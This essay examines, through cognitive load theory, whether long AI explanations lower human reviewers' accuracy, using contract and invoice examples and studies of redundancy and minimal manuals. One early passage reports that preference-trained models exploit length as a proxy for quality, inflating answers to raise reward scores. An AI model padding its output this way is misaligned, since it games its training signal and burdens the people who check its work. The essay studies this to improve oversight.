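# Do long AI explanations make human reviewers less accurate? The prediction from cognitive load theory

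## Cognitive load and the case against long AI explanations

AI systems draft contracts, write software and summarise medical records. In many of these uses, a human reviewer has to decide whether the output is right before anyone acts on it. The output usually comes with an explanation, text that justifies the output or describes how the system produced it. Explanations often run to several paragraphs. Some products also display the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model generates before its answer. The reviewer reads some or all of this text, then accepts or rejects the output.

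Cognitive load theory gives a reason to doubt that longer explanations help reviewers check an AI's work. The psychologist John Sweller and colleagues have developed the theory since the 1980s through research on teaching. It starts from the fact that people do their conscious thinking in working memory, which can hold very little at once. According to the theory, material a student doesn't need takes up room there and impairs learning. If the same is true of reviewers, long explanations should make their decisions worse.

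Suppose a company asks an AI system for the last day on which it can give notice to end a supply contract. The system answers "2 October" and adds five paragraphs. To check the date, the reviewer needs to know that the contract ends on 31 December and that either side must give 90 days' notice. The five paragraphs contain both facts, along with a restatement of the request, a remark on why notice periods matter, a discussion of several irrelevant clauses, and a closing summary. According to the argument from cognitive load, the reviewer would catch a wrong date more often without the padding.

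### Why the explanations are long

Training is part of the reason AI explanations are long. Developers commonly tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. If scores rise with length, the answers get longer, whether or not the added words are useful.

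*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters on three sets of preference data. On one of them, WebGPT, which contains long-form answers to general questions, RLHF increased the average answer from 100 tokens to 230 (a token is a word or part of one). When the researchers compared answers of similar length, only about 2% of the improvement in reward remained. They then replaced the reward model with a score based only on how close an answer came to a target length. The model trained this way won 56% of comparisons against the starting model, while the one trained with ordinary RLHF won 58%. AI models, not people, judged these comparisons, and the researchers warn that such judges may themselves favour longer answers. The similar win rates are therefore better evidence of what the training optimises than of what people like.

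People favor longer answers only slightly. In the human preference data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. Training can turn a small skew into a large one, according to work collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared models with people directly. They used a language model to make answers wordier and found that preference models picked the wordy version 60.1% of the time. They did the same for four other surface features, including jargon and vagueness. Averaged over all five, the presence of a feature correlated positively with a strong reward model's choices (0.36) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12).

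By 2026 the pattern was less uniform. *BA-DPO* (September 2026) still reports that preference-trained models tend to exploit length as a proxy for quality, and traces the bias to human annotators' labels. But *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that while one reward model favoured verbose answers, state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalise them. All these measurements concern whole answers to users' questions, so we can only infer, though reasonably, that the same training also lengthens explanations for reviewers.

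### Working memory, schemas and element interactivity

Working memory is where people hold and combine the information they are thinking about. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 1998) puts its capacity at about seven items when a person merely holds them, and at two or three when the person has to compare, organise or otherwise work on them. New items last a few seconds, and almost all of them are gone after about 20 seconds unless the person deliberately rehearses them, according to experiments from the 1950s described in *Cognitive Load Theory* (Kalyuga, 2011).

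People can read a contract despite the limits of working memory because they also draw on long-term memory, which has no practical limit and stores knowledge as schemas. A schema is an organised piece of knowledge that lets many elements count as one. The classic evidence comes from chess. Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Grandmasters placed most of the pieces correctly, and weaker players placed far fewer. When William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the test with random positions, the grandmasters' advantage vanished. So the grandmasters' advantage came from having learned to recognise thousands of configurations, each of which took up a single place in working memory. Their working memories were not bigger. A lawyer who handles contracts every week has the same kind of advantage over a new colleague,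 who still has to work out what "90 days before expiry" means.

How heavily some material loads working memory depends on its element interactivity: how many pieces of information a person must hold in mind together in order to understand it. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, contrast a vocabulary list with an equation. A student who has to memorise that Na stands for sodium, Cl for chlorine, Fe for iron and Cu for copper can learn each pair without a thought for the others. Extending the list to the whole periodic table makes the job long and difficult, yet at no moment does the student have to hold more than one pair. Solving an equation is different:

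3x = 9
3x/3 = 9/3
x = 3

These three lines contain 15 symbols, and Chen and colleagues treat each as an element that a beginner must process together with the rest. For example, dividing the left side by 3 makes sense only in relation to what happens on the right. Someone who knows algebra retrieves the whole procedure from long-term memory and deals with far fewer elements, perhaps one. Element interactivity therefore depends on both the material and the person. It is also hard to measure. Chen and colleagues concede that a person's stored knowledge can only be estimated, through tests or a teacher's judgement, and Kalyuga describes existing estimates as very rough.

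### Two types of load, and for a time three

Intrinsic load is the demand that the task itself places on working memory, given what the person already knows. The reviewer checking the notice date bears this load when keeping the end date and the 90 days in mind while counting backwards. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented and does not serve the task. Searching five paragraphs for the two facts adds extraneous load, as does working out whether the passage on irrelevant clauses changes anything.

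The two add up, and trouble starts when

intrinsic load + extraneous load > working memory capacity.

Sweller and colleagues wrote in 1998 that the combination of high intrinsic and high extraneous load "may be fatal to learning". The same poor presentation may do no harm when the task is easy, because the learner has working memory to spare. Researchers at first considered only extraneous load. As Kalyuga recounts, they added intrinsic load to the theory after experiments in which some changes in presentation failed to produce the expected effects because the material was too simple to strain working memory.

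The 1998 paper introduced a third type, germane load, for the effort that goes into building schemas. A student with capacity left over can use it for tasks such as answering questions about a worked example or filling in its missing steps. This effort helps the student learn, but it also occupies working memory, so the three types together had to fit within the limit.

In 2011, Kalyuga argued that germane load was redundant, because intrinsic load already covers the work of connecting the elements a student has to learn. No experimental result had required it either. Theorists had added it because it seemed odd for a theory of learning to treat load only as something to reduce. Worse, it invited circular explanations, in which a teaching method improves learning because it raises germane load, and the load is judged germane because learning improved.

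Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, who originated the three-part sum, gave it up because it did not fit the data. Their 2019 review, *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, explains that if germane load simply replaced extraneous load, cutting extraneous load would leave the total unchanged, but numerous studies had found that the total fell. They now define germane load as the working memory resources that a person devotes to dealing with intrinsic load. Germane load therefore adds nothing to the total, which is why Kalyuga, Chen and colleagues, and many other authors use only two types of load.

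The revision removes an easy defence of long AI explanations. Under the older scheme, a designer could call almost any extra paragraph germane by arguing that thinking about it must do the reader some good. With two types, each passage either serves the reader's task or is extraneous. That depends on the task, since Kalyuga ties intrinsic load to the specific goal a person is pursuing. A paragraph on why notice periods matter may be intrinsic for a trainee studying contract law and extraneous for a reviewer with one date to check. If a long explanation turns out to lower accuracy, labelling the surplus text "extraneous" afterwards would be circular, which is Kalyuga's circle again. A fair experiment therefore has to sort the needed text from the unneeded before the results come in.

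### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case against long explanations runs as follows.

1. Words that do not serve the reviewer's task add extraneous load.
2. Much of a long AI explanation does not serve that task.
3. Reviewers process those words, and the total load then exceeds their working memory capacity.
4. Overload lowers the accuracy of judgement as it lowers learning.

Therefore long AI explanations lower reviewers' accuracy.

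The conclusion depends on all of these premises. If the first were false, extra text would only take up some of the reviewer's time. The evidence for it comes mainly from classrooms, where researchers have documented the redundancy effect, in which people can learn less when unneeded or repeated information is added.

If the second premise fails, length is not a fault, and shortening an explanation removes things the reviewer needs. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Kim and Kim, 2026) provides some evidence for the premise. It tested ten models on 1,024 textbook-based questions in physics, biology and history, each asking for only one kind of account, such as an economic explanation of the fall of Rome. On average, a question had about five valid lines of reasoning, of which about two fitted the request. Only about 40% of the lines of reasoning in GPT-5's answers belonged to the requested account,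 and the rest were accurate but unrequested. An answer that included every valid line would have scored 41%.

When Kim and Kim supplied only source documents about the requested account, answers became 29.5% shorter on average, but more than half of the reasoning in GPT-5's answers still fell outside the request. An explicit instruction to leave out the other accounts raised GPT-5's score from 49% to 52% but slightly lowered the scores of the three other models that received it. Kim and Kim did not test readers, so their results concern the amount of unrequested reasoning, not its effect on readers.

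Surplus is harder to define for a reviewer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces YapBench, a benchmark that measures how much longer chatbots' answers are than the shortest one that is still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user. For the contract question, that answer would be "2 October", which is enough for someone who trusts the system but doesn't help a reviewer check it. The reviewer could usually do without the passage on irrelevant clauses, but if the system has wrongly dismissed an amendment that moved the end of the contract to 30 June, that passage would show the mistake.

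The third premise claims that reviewers read the padding and that reading it overloads them, and either claim could be false even if the other is true. Padding adds no load for a reviewer who skips it, though skipping may cause other problems. A reviewer who does read it may stay well within capacity, because the text stays on the page and nobody has to remember the first paragraph while reading the fourth. Someone who reads the remark on why notice periods matter and sees that it is irrelevant can put it out of mind within seconds. Overload is more likely when the padding is mixed in with information the reviewer needs, so that they have to attend to both at once, and when the check is already demanding. Counting back 90 days from a known date is probably too easy for padding to matter much, but tracing a fault through six interdependent clauses may be hard enough that it does.

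Sweller and colleagues pointed out in 1998 that students may also compensate for a heavier load by investing more effort, which keeps their performance constant within the limits of their capacity. A reviewer with time and motivation might do the same, in which case a bad explanation would cause tiredness or delay without reducing accuracy. But the 2019 review by Sweller and colleagues gives advice for a situation close to the reviewer's. Supportive information, which explains how a field is organised and how to approach its problems, usually has high element interactivity, and they expect that studying it while performing the task "would almost certainly cause cognitive overload". They recommend presenting it beforehand, or at least separately. On this view, the middle of a decision is the worst time for a reviewer to meet an unfamiliar chain of reasoning.

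The fourth premise extends the argument beyond the classroom, and the theory's own literature contains evidence for and against it. The 1998 paper cites an experiment in which Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon gave people puzzles with identical structure but differently worded rules. Some versions were up to 16 times harder than others. The experimenters thought that unfamiliar rules used up working memory and left little for finding a solution. If so, load can hurt performance on the task at hand as well as later learning. But the same paper also describes students who solve problems by working back from the goal. It calls this strategy efficient for reaching the answer, but says it imposes a very heavy load that interferes with learning. A reviewer needs a correct verdict and doesn't need to learn anything, so it matters a good deal which of the two cases reviewing resembles.

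In this chain, word count is only a rough sign of unneeded processing, and it can mislead. The system could have justified its date with just "cl. 14.2(b), as varied by sched. 3", but the reviewer would then have to go back and forth between two parts of the contract while remembering half a sentence. Kalyuga identifies this kind of search, in which people must recall some elements while they look for others, as a source of extraneous load. Extra words can also reduce load. Chen and colleagues mention writing down some of the interacting elements as a way to reduce what working memory has to hold, and an explanation that sets out the end date, the notice period and the subtraction on three lines does that for the reviewer.

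Kalyuga insists that cognitive load means the intensity of processing at a given moment, so a very long vocabulary list can impose a low load from beginning to end. He considers and rejects Wolfgang Schnotz's proposal to count the total amount of processing as load. Length may still matter indirectly, because Sweller and colleagues (2019) accept evidence that working memory capacity itself shrinks after sustained mental effort and recovers with rest. If reading AI explanations takes enough effort to have that effect, padding that did no harm in the morning's first output could leave the reviewer with less capacity for the fortieth.

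## What experiments on learning found about extra text

The argument's first premise, that unneeded words burden readers, rests mostly on experiments with students and trainees. Experimenters write two or more versions of a lesson, usually assign people to them at random, and test everyone afterwards. They use questions about what the lesson said to measure retention, and questions that require applying it to a new problem to measure transfer. When the group that received extra material scores lower, researchers call the result a redundancy effect.

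Extra material in an AI explanation can be repetition, irrelevant detail or elaboration. In the five paragraphs about the supply contract, the restated request and the closing summary repeat what the reviewer already has. The discussion of clauses that have no bearing on the date is irrelevant. The remark on why notice periods matter is elaboration, because it is true and on the subject but goes further than the task requires. In *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning*, Trypke, Stebner and Wirth (2023) note that cognitive load theory calls both repeated and unneeded information "redundant" and recommends deleting both. Experimental results on whether deletion helps are more mixed.

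### Diagrams that need no commentary

Paul Chandler and John Sweller reported the best-known evidence in *Cognitive Load Theory and the Format of Instruction* (1991), which describes six experiments with lessons on electrical engineering and biology. They started with the layout of text and diagrams, a slightly different problem from extra text. Technical manuals often print a diagram with its explanation underneath, so the reader has to hold each sentence in mind, find the part it refers to and fit the two together. The split-attention effect is that people learn less from this layout than from one that puts each sentence beside the part it describes. It occurs when neither the text nor the diagram makes sense without the other.

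In Experiment 1, Chandler and Sweller compared two kinds of instructions in an industrial training course over three months. Some trainees used conventional instructions, and others used integrated ones, with the text merged into the diagrams. Trainees had to combine the text and diagrams to understand the material, and those with integrated instructions did better throughout. Experiment 2 used topics that people could understand without combining text and diagram, and the integrated layout had no advantage.

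In Experiments 3 to 5, the researchers examined explanations that looked useful but were not essential, such as a commentary on a diagram. These could lower performance even when they were placed inside the diagram, next to the parts they described. One diagram showed how blood flows through the heart, the lungs and the rest of the body. Students could see from it that blood from the lungs enters the left atrium, and a sentence in the commentary repeated this. Students learned more from the diagram without the commentary.

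Even if a sentence that repeats a diagram is correct and easy to read, the student has to find out that it is a duplicate, which, according to Trypke and colleagues, takes working memory that the student could have used for the diagram. Moving the sentence into the diagram doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, since people can skip a block of text at the bottom of a page more easily than words in the middle of a picture.

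In Experiment 6, Chandler and Sweller reorganised the material so that its separate parts made no sense alone, and integration helped again. The same sentence can therefore be necessary for one reader and a burden to another, depending on whether they could understand the material without it. By this rule, a paragraph that paraphrases the notice clause doesn't help a reviewer who has the clause on screen and understands it, but a reviewer who can't follow the clause needs that paragraph, preferably right beside the clause.

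*Cognition and Instruction* published the six experiments with two commentaries. According to the journal's *Editor's Comment* (1991), Chandler and Sweller wanted to show that cognitive load theory was useful because it led to new and effective ways of teaching, and did not claim to be testing it. Both commentators doubted the strategy of separating these two aims. One of them, Susan Goldman, argued that the theory constrains designers less than Chandler and Sweller suggested, leaving many specific choices to intuition. She added that other theories recommend similar designs and that these experiments cannot distinguish between the theories. She also thought that cognitive load theory could not explain some of the differences between the experiments' results.

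The choice between rival theories matters most for AI explanations. Someone deciding whether to print a commentary under a diagram can rely on the test scores alone, but the case against long AI explanations also depends on why extra text does harm. If it overloads working memory, it should do most harm when the reviewer's check is hard. If it takes up time or draws attention to the wrong thing, the difficulty of the check may matter much less.

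### Repetition on a screen

Later researchers mostly studied repetition in animations and videos. In *Cognitive Constraints on Multimedia Learning*, Mayer, Heiser and Lonn (2001) showed college students a narrated animation of how lightning forms. Some students also saw on-screen text, which summarised the narration in the first experiment and duplicated it in the second. In both experiments, students with the text scored lower on retention and transfer than those without it.

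Mayer and colleagues attribute the loss to students having to divide their visual attention between the animation and the words. Even a summary did harm, so the number of words cannot have been decisive. Students can also miss part of an animation while they are reading. A reviewer with a written explanation has no animation to watch and can read one thing after another.

This difference limits how far most research on redundancy applies to AI explanations. Trypke and colleagues reviewed 63 experiments from 1991 to 2021 and sorted them by how the extra material reached the learner. Of these, 44 added written text to narrated pictures or animations, 11 added it to pictures, 7 added it to narration, and 4 added narration to pictures (a few experiments count more than once). None of the four arrangements used written text alone, as most AI explanations do.

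Overlap in content between two sources tended to help learning, though the effect depended on how much the learners already knew, so the review doesn't support a general rule against repetition either. Written text helped when it accompanied narration but hurt when it competed with pictures. The review's sorting of studies is rough because many publications gave no information about the lessons, and Trypke and colleagues had to rely on the experimenters' statements about what was duplicated.

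A more recent experiment produced the opposite of a redundancy effect. In *Is it not too redundant?* (Désiron, Endres and Schneider, 2026), 101 students watched a 23-minute video tutorial on Photoshop. Everyone heard the same narration. One group saw only labels naming the tools as the narrator mentioned them. A second group also saw a red frame around the tool's place in the toolbar. The other three groups each saw one more layer of frames than the group before, first around the label, then around the workspace, and finally around particular areas inside it. Each frame repeated something the narrator was saying at that moment.

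Students with more frames scored higher, the opposite of what we would expect if repetition were harmful in itself. The trend explained about 12% of the variation in retention and 14% in transfer, after Désiron and colleagues adjusted for how well the students already knew the software. Students with more frames also reported less extraneous load. Students' confidence in what they had learned did not differ reliably between the groups, so they seem not to have noticed the benefit.

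But a frame takes no time to read, and it saves the student from searching a crowded screen. The experiment is good evidence that some repetition helps, but we can learn little from it about a paragraph that repeats another paragraph. In the contract example, the closest equivalent to the frame would be a highlight on the notice clause in the contract itself.

### Interesting but irrelevant additions

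Textbook authors like to add anecdotes to keep readers interested. Researchers call such additions seductive details if they are interesting but irrelevant to what the lesson teaches. In a lesson on how lightning forms, a story about someone struck by lightning is a seductive detail. When Mayer, Heiser and Lonn added such details to the narration of their animation, students did worse on transfer.

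Günter Daniel Rey (2012) combined the experiments up to that time in *A review of research and a meta-analysis of the seductive detail effect*. Seductive details lowered retention by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and transfer by 0.48. Sundararajan and Adesope (2020), in *Keep It Coherent*, found an overall loss of 0.33 standard deviations. A loss of that size puts the average student who received the details at about the 37th percentile of those who did not. The effect is modest, but a teacher could avoid it just by cutting the details.

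These figures show that irrelevant material does harm, but they don't show how. Shannon Harp and Richard Mayer tried to find out in *How Seductive Details Do Their Damage* (1998). They gave students a passage on lightning, with or without seductive details, and tried to reduce the harm by highlighting the main ideas, telling students the learning objectives in advance, and adding signals that made the structure of the passage clear. None of these remedies worked. The details did more damage at the beginning of the passage than at the end.

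Harp and Mayer concluded that the details bring the wrong schema to mind. A student who reads about lightning injuries first organises the rest of the passage around injuries, and the explanation of rising air and electrical charge doesn't fit. Simple overload explains the result less well, because the passage contains the same material wherever the details appear. If Harp and Mayer are right, the number of irrelevant words in an AI explanation may matter less than their position. If an explanation opens with a paragraph on penalties for early termination, the reviewer might read the rest with penalties in mind, although the question was about notice.

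The effect may not be the same size for AI explanations. The experimenters chose these details because they were interesting, and the padding in AI explanations seldom is. A reviewer may find it easy to ignore a dull paragraph about inapplicable clauses, in which case a third of a standard deviation is an overestimate. But that paragraph may also be harder to recognise as irrelevant than an anecdote about a lightning victim in an account of electrical charge, because a discussion of clause 9 looks much like a discussion of clause 14.

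### Summaries, full lessons and short manuals

The experiments closest to the complaint about wordy AI systems compare a long account of a subject with a short one. *When Less Is More* (Mayer, Bove and colleagues, 1996) made this comparison, again with college students learning how lightning forms. Some students read a full textbook-style lesson, some received a summary consisting of a series of simple illustrations with short captions that covered the main steps, and some received both. Students who received only the summary recalled the steps and solved transfer problems as well as the other students, or better.

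Two follow-up experiments showed the limits of this result. The summary stopped working when the researchers removed either the captions or the illustrations, which shows that a summary can be cut too far. It became less effective when they kept both and added text. This is close to a direct test of padding, because the students still had the useful core but benefited less from it when there was more to read.

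Reder and Anderson (1980), in *A comparison of texts and their summaries*, had already found a similar advantage with longer material. They summarized the main points of chapters from college textbooks in several fields. People who studied the summaries did better than people who studied the full chapters when tested 20 minutes, a week, and 6 to 12 months later, both on questions taken directly from the text and on questions that required them to combine facts. The summary group also found it easier to learn new, related material.

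To test whether readers of the full chapters did worse because they could not tell which points were important, Reder and Anderson underlined the main points. Readers of the summaries still did better. The surrounding detail evidently interfered with learning even when readers knew which points were important. That fits the first premise well, but it also fits a simpler account, in which the reader of a chapter spends time on details that the reader of a summary can spend on the main points. Summaries also have an advantage in any test of main points, because somebody has already decided what the reader will need. A person who needed a detail that the summary left out would have been better off with the chapter.

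Reading a computer manual is more like reading at work than studying a textbook chapter is. In the 1980s John Carroll and his coworkers at IBM watched people learn to use word processors from self-instruction manuals. *The Minimal Manual* (Carroll, Smith-Kerker and colleagues, 1987) reports that the learners wanted to type a letter and had little patience with anything else. One of them flipped through the pages and remarked, "This is just information." Learners skipped sections that seemed irrelevant, including some that turned out to be crucial. Manual writers often responded by adding material, such as a chapter on how to use the book or an instruction to read everything before doing anything. Carroll and colleagues thought the extra length made people even less inclined to read the manuals.

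The researchers first replaced a manual with a set of cards that contained about an eighth as much text. Learners with the cards spent less than half as long learning and made half as many errors. On a test afterwards, they accomplished 50% more than the other learners in half the time. Some of them still asked for a proper manual, so the researchers wrote the Minimal Manual. It had 45 pages, less than a quarter as many as the commercial manual. The researchers left out all repetition, previews, reviews and rote exercises, along with the index, the welcome chapter and the appendix on troubleshooting. First-time users learned the word processor in 40% less time and retained their skills 58% better.

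These are large gains, but the shorter length explains only part of them. Learners with the Minimal Manual created their first document after seven pages, while those with the commercial manual didn't until page 70. The short manual's chapters had titles such as "Printing Something on Paper" instead of "Menus, Messages, and Helps". Carroll and colleagues also added explanations of how to recognise a mistake and recover from it, which the usual self-instruction manual lacked because its writers assumed that learners would make no mistakes. They acknowledge that a manual cannot be as brief as possible and also give the most help with errors.

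*Designing Minimal Computer Manuals from Scratch* describes a manual for Unix e-mail that had about 13% of the pages of its commercial rival. In a trial with 30 novices, those who used it learned 30% faster and did better on individual tasks. But here too the designers changed much more than the length. They asked experts what novices would need to know, watched how novices did, and tested the seventh version of the manual.

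Black, Carroll and McGuigan (1987), in *What kind of minimal instruction manual is the most effective*, came closer to isolating the effect of length. They wrote four versions of a word processor manual. The skeletal version stated only the essential information. The lengthy version added nonessential explanation and description, and the rehearsal version added opportunities to practise. The inferential version left users to work out some of the essential information themselves.

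The inferential version led to the best learning, particularly on realistic tasks. Cognitive load theory does not obviously predict this. Inferring a missing step is extra work, so on the simplest reading of the theory, someone learning to use a new machine should do better if the manual states the step. A plausible explanation is that people remember what they have worked out. If so, part of the benefit of short instructions comes from the effort they leave to the learner and has little to do with relieving working memory. That benefit is valuable to someone who will use the machine again, but it is much less clear that it has any value to a reviewer, who needs a verdict on one output.

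### What the reader already knows

Guidance that helps novices can hinder people who know more, which is called the expertise reversal effect. Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller showed this with electrical trainees in *Levels of Expertise and Instructional Design* (1998). Inexperienced trainees could not understand a circuit diagram by itself and learned best when the explanatory text was inside it. As they gained experience, the text helped less, and eventually they did better with the diagram alone.

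The theory explains this through schemas. An experienced electrician recognises the circuit as a familiar type and doesn't need the text, but still has to read it and reconcile it with what they already know. The same commentary is therefore intrinsic to a beginner's task but extraneous to an expert's.

Something similar happens with text alone. In *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996) gave junior high school students different versions of a science text, some of which spelled out how each idea connected to the next while others left the connections to the reader. Students who knew little about the subject benefited from the fuller version, while those who knew more benefited from the sparser one, at least on questions that required inference or problem solving. The pattern was different for simple recall. McNamara and colleagues think that knowledgeable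 readers had to think harder to fill the gaps, which is close to what Black and colleagues saw with their inferential manual. The beginners lacked the knowledge to fill them.

These results concern elaborating text, which is the hardest kind to classify in an AI explanation. A lawyer who handles contracts every week doesn't need a sentence saying that notice periods normally run backwards from the end of the contract, but a new colleague may be unable to check the date without it. No single length suits both readers, and a system cannot identify the surplus sentences without information about who will read its explanation.

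The reversal does not appear every time. In a study of 136 university students, Gorbunova, Kapuza and colleagues (2025, *Rethinking pre-training*) used concept maps and a glossary to introduce the essential terms and procedures before a set of problems. This introduction should have been redundant for students who already knew more about the subject, yet it reduced extraneous load for them as well as for the others. The finding is about load during the problems, not how much students learned. The timing may explain part of the result, because students met the extra material before they started and did not have to process it while working. Sweller and colleagues recommend presenting supportive information this way.

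The difficulty of the lesson should matter too. Trypke and colleagues point out that the theory predicts less harm from redundant information when element interactivity is low. That could explain why some experiments find no redundancy effect, but only if the experimenters estimated the interactivity before they saw the scores.

The experiments support a weaker version of the first premise. Irrelevant text usually reduces learning somewhat. Elaboration can help people who are new to the subject but hinder those who already know it. Repetition may raise or lower learning. The clearest harm occurs when people have to split their attention between written words and a picture, which reviewers rarely have to do.

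### What the tests measured

Almost all of these scores come from tests of what people knew or could do after studying. Trypke and colleagues included only experiments that gave learners such a test. Désiron and colleagues asked students 21 questions about the functions of Photoshop's tools, then eight that required them to apply what they had learned. Reder and Anderson asked some of their questions up to a year later. The studies of manuals also observed people at work, recording how long they took, how many tasks they completed and how they dealt with errors.

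But the errors in those studies were ones the learners made themselves, such as an accidental blank line in a letter. None of the experimenters discussed here planted a mistake in the lesson and counted how many people noticed it. The lessons were meant to be correct, so a student who believed every sentence could still get full marks.

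## How checking an output differs from learning

A student can usually safely believe a lesson, but a reviewer who believed every explanation would approve every wrong output. This is one of four differences between learning and checking that affect the case against long explanations. A single invoice can illustrate all four.

### One invoice, two explanations

A company has an AI system check its suppliers' invoices. One supplier has billed $4,180 for March, for 38 hours of work at $110 an hour. Under clause 6 of the contract, the company pays for at most 35 hours a month, so it owes

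min(38, 35) × $110 = 35 × $110 = $3,850.

The system nevertheless approves $4,180, which is $330 too much.

Suppose the AI attaches this explanation: "The supplier billed 38 hours at $110, the rate in the contract. That comes to $4,180." Both sentences are true and relevant.

Now suppose it attaches the eight sentences in the table below instead, and two people read them. One is a trainee who has just joined the accounts department and wants to learn how to check an invoice. The other is a reviewer who already knows how and has to decide whether the company should pay this one. The reviewer has the invoice on screen and the contract in another file.

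In the table, a sentence is needed if it serves the reader's goal and repeated if the reader already has the information. It is irrelevant if it is unrelated to the goal, and misleading if believing it would lead the reader to a wrong conclusion.

| Sentence in the long explanation | For the trainee | For the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The task is to decide whether to pay the supplier's March invoice. | Repeated | Repeated |
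| To check an hourly invoice, multiply the hours by the agreed rate and apply any limit in the contract. | Needed | Repeated |
| The weekly timesheets show 12, 9, 10 and 7 hours, which makes 38. | Irrelevant | Needed |
| At the contract rate of $110, 38 hours come to $4,180. | Needed | Needed |
| Under clause 6, the client pays for at most 35 hours a month. | Needed | Needed |
| Hourly contracts are common in design work because its scope is hard to predict. | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
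| The hours billed are in line with the contract. | Misleading | Misleading |
| The invoice should therefore be paid in full, at $4,180. | Misleading | Repeated |

The trainee and the reviewer each need three of the eight sentences, but not the same three. The reviewer needs the weekly figures because the system might have added them up wrongly, but the trainee doesn't, because any numbers would illustrate the method. The final sentence gives the trainee the wrong answer to a worked example and only repeats the output that the reviewer is checking.

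Reviewers don't know in advance where a mistake is, so they need every sentence that could expose one, including those with the weekly figures, which turn out to be correct. An experimenter who planted the error knows where it is and could easily count the other steps as padding.

By this classification, both readers need both sentences of the short explanation. But someone who relies on it cannot find the mistake, because the rate and the multiplication are right and the cap is missing. The long explanation has eight sentences, five of which the reviewer does not need, but it contains both the 38 and the 35, and a reader who compares them will see that the company is about to overpay.

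This assumes that the reviewer doesn't always open the contract. A reviewer who always does will find clause 6 with either explanation, and gains nothing from the five extra sentences. But if only one reviewer in ten opens the contract after reading the short explanation, the long one prevents more overpayments as long as more than one in ten of its readers discover the cap, either in the explanation or in the contract.

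The reviewer needs the 35-hour cap to check the bill, and quoting it takes few words. "The supplier billed 38 hours at $110. Under clause 6, the client pays for at most 35" is as short as the original short explanation and more useful than either the short or the long one.

### The goal decides what is extraneous

The table has two columns because whether a sentence is surplus depends on the reader's goal. Kalyuga and Singh (2016) point out in *Rethinking the Boundaries of Cognitive Load Theory in Complex Learning* that the theory originally assumed all instruction aims at the acquisition of schemas. It divided load into intrinsic and extraneous by whether the mental work served that aim. Taken literally, this definition would class the effort of adding up 12, 9, 10 and 7 when checking the invoice as extraneous load, because it builds no lasting knowledge, even though the addition is part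 of the reviewer's job.

Kalyuga and Singh themselves offer a defence of the theory. They treat schema acquisition as one of several goals a learner may pursue at different stages, and judge each activity by its own goal. They use this idea to reconcile research on worked examples, which favours giving beginners full guidance from the start, with research on "productive failure", which has found that beginners may benefit from attempting a problem with little guidance before being taught the solution. The findings need not conflict if the activities have different goals, for instance if the early attempt is meant to show students what they don't yet know.

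*Rethinking cognitive load theory* (Kalyuga and Plass, 2025) revises the theory as a whole. According to NYU Steinhardt's announcement of the book, the revised version starts from the specific goal of each activity, allows goals other than schema acquisition, and defines both types of load more broadly. The older rules can also accommodate a different goal. Sweller and colleagues hold that intrinsic load changes only if the learner's expertise or what there is to learn changes. Replacing "learn how to check invoices" with "find out whether the company owes $4,180" changes what there is to learn.

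So the theory can accommodate the reviewer's goal, although both revisions concern instruction and would have to be extended to people who aren't being taught. The experimental findings are harder to transfer than the definitions. Chandler and Sweller found that students learned more about blood flow without a commentary, which was unnecessary for learning. Their result doesn't show what happens when text is unnecessary for learning but necessary for checking, as the weekly figures are.

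In the invoice example, the premise that much of a long AI explanation doesn't serve the reviewer's task holds, since five of the eight sentences are surplus. But the surplus has to be judged by what the reviewer needs. Judging it by what a learner or an ordinary user needs would wrongly treat the weekly figures as padding and the general rule about hourly invoices as useful to an experienced reviewer.

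### A verdict instead of a schema

Learning requires remembering the material later, but a reviewer can forget an invoice as soon as the decision is made. Evidence that overload impairs learning therefore counts against long explanations only if overload also makes reviewers' decisions less accurate.

A defender of the theory could answer that working memory limits any kind of thinking. The theory also started with problem solving. Sweller first described it in full in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988), and solving a problem seems much closer to checking an invoice than studying a diagram of the heart does.

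The 1988 article concerns working back from the goal, which psychologists call means-ends analysis. Sweller and colleagues give the example of a car that accelerates uniformly from rest for one minute, reaching 2 km per minute, and ask how far it has travelled. A student may work backwards from the distance to the average speed, then to the final speed. The average is 1 km per minute, so the answer is 1 km. While working backwards, the student has to keep track of the goal, the current position, the difference between them, the possible steps and any intermediate goals.

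The student can answer "1 km" correctly and still learn very little about how to solve such problems. Sweller's argument gives no reason to think that the answer gets worse too. If anything, it shows that performance and learning can differ, which makes it hard to infer one from the other.

The remedy from this research would suit reviewers poorly. Teachers can remove the specific goal and ask students to calculate as many of the car's variables as they can. Students then have no target to work back from, so they carry less load and learn more. A reviewer who was similarly told to find out whatever they can from the invoice and the contract might learn a lot about the contract without comparing 38 with 35.

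The defender has a stronger case with the general point about working memory. Sweller and colleagues say that its limits apply to new information and effectively disappear for information that a person retrieves from long-term memory. Reviewers are rarely exempt from these limits, because the hours listed on an invoice are new even to someone who has handled a thousand others.

In a 2019 experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 50 participants, most of them professional software developers, reviewed one small and two larger changes to an open-source program. The researchers had added defects to the code, and they measured each participant's working memory capacity. Participants with more capacity tended to find more of the delocalised defects, which a reader can identify only by looking at separate parts of the code. This association was moderate, and there was almost no association for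 other defects.

The mistake in the invoice is delocalised: a reviewer can find it only by comparing the figure of 38 hours with clause 6. If the mistake were instead a wrong account number that the reviewer could recognise at sight, this evidence suggests that someone with little working memory to spare would be about as likely as anyone else to catch it. This pattern matches what the theory says about element interactivity, and is the best available evidence that working memory matters to checking as well as to learning.

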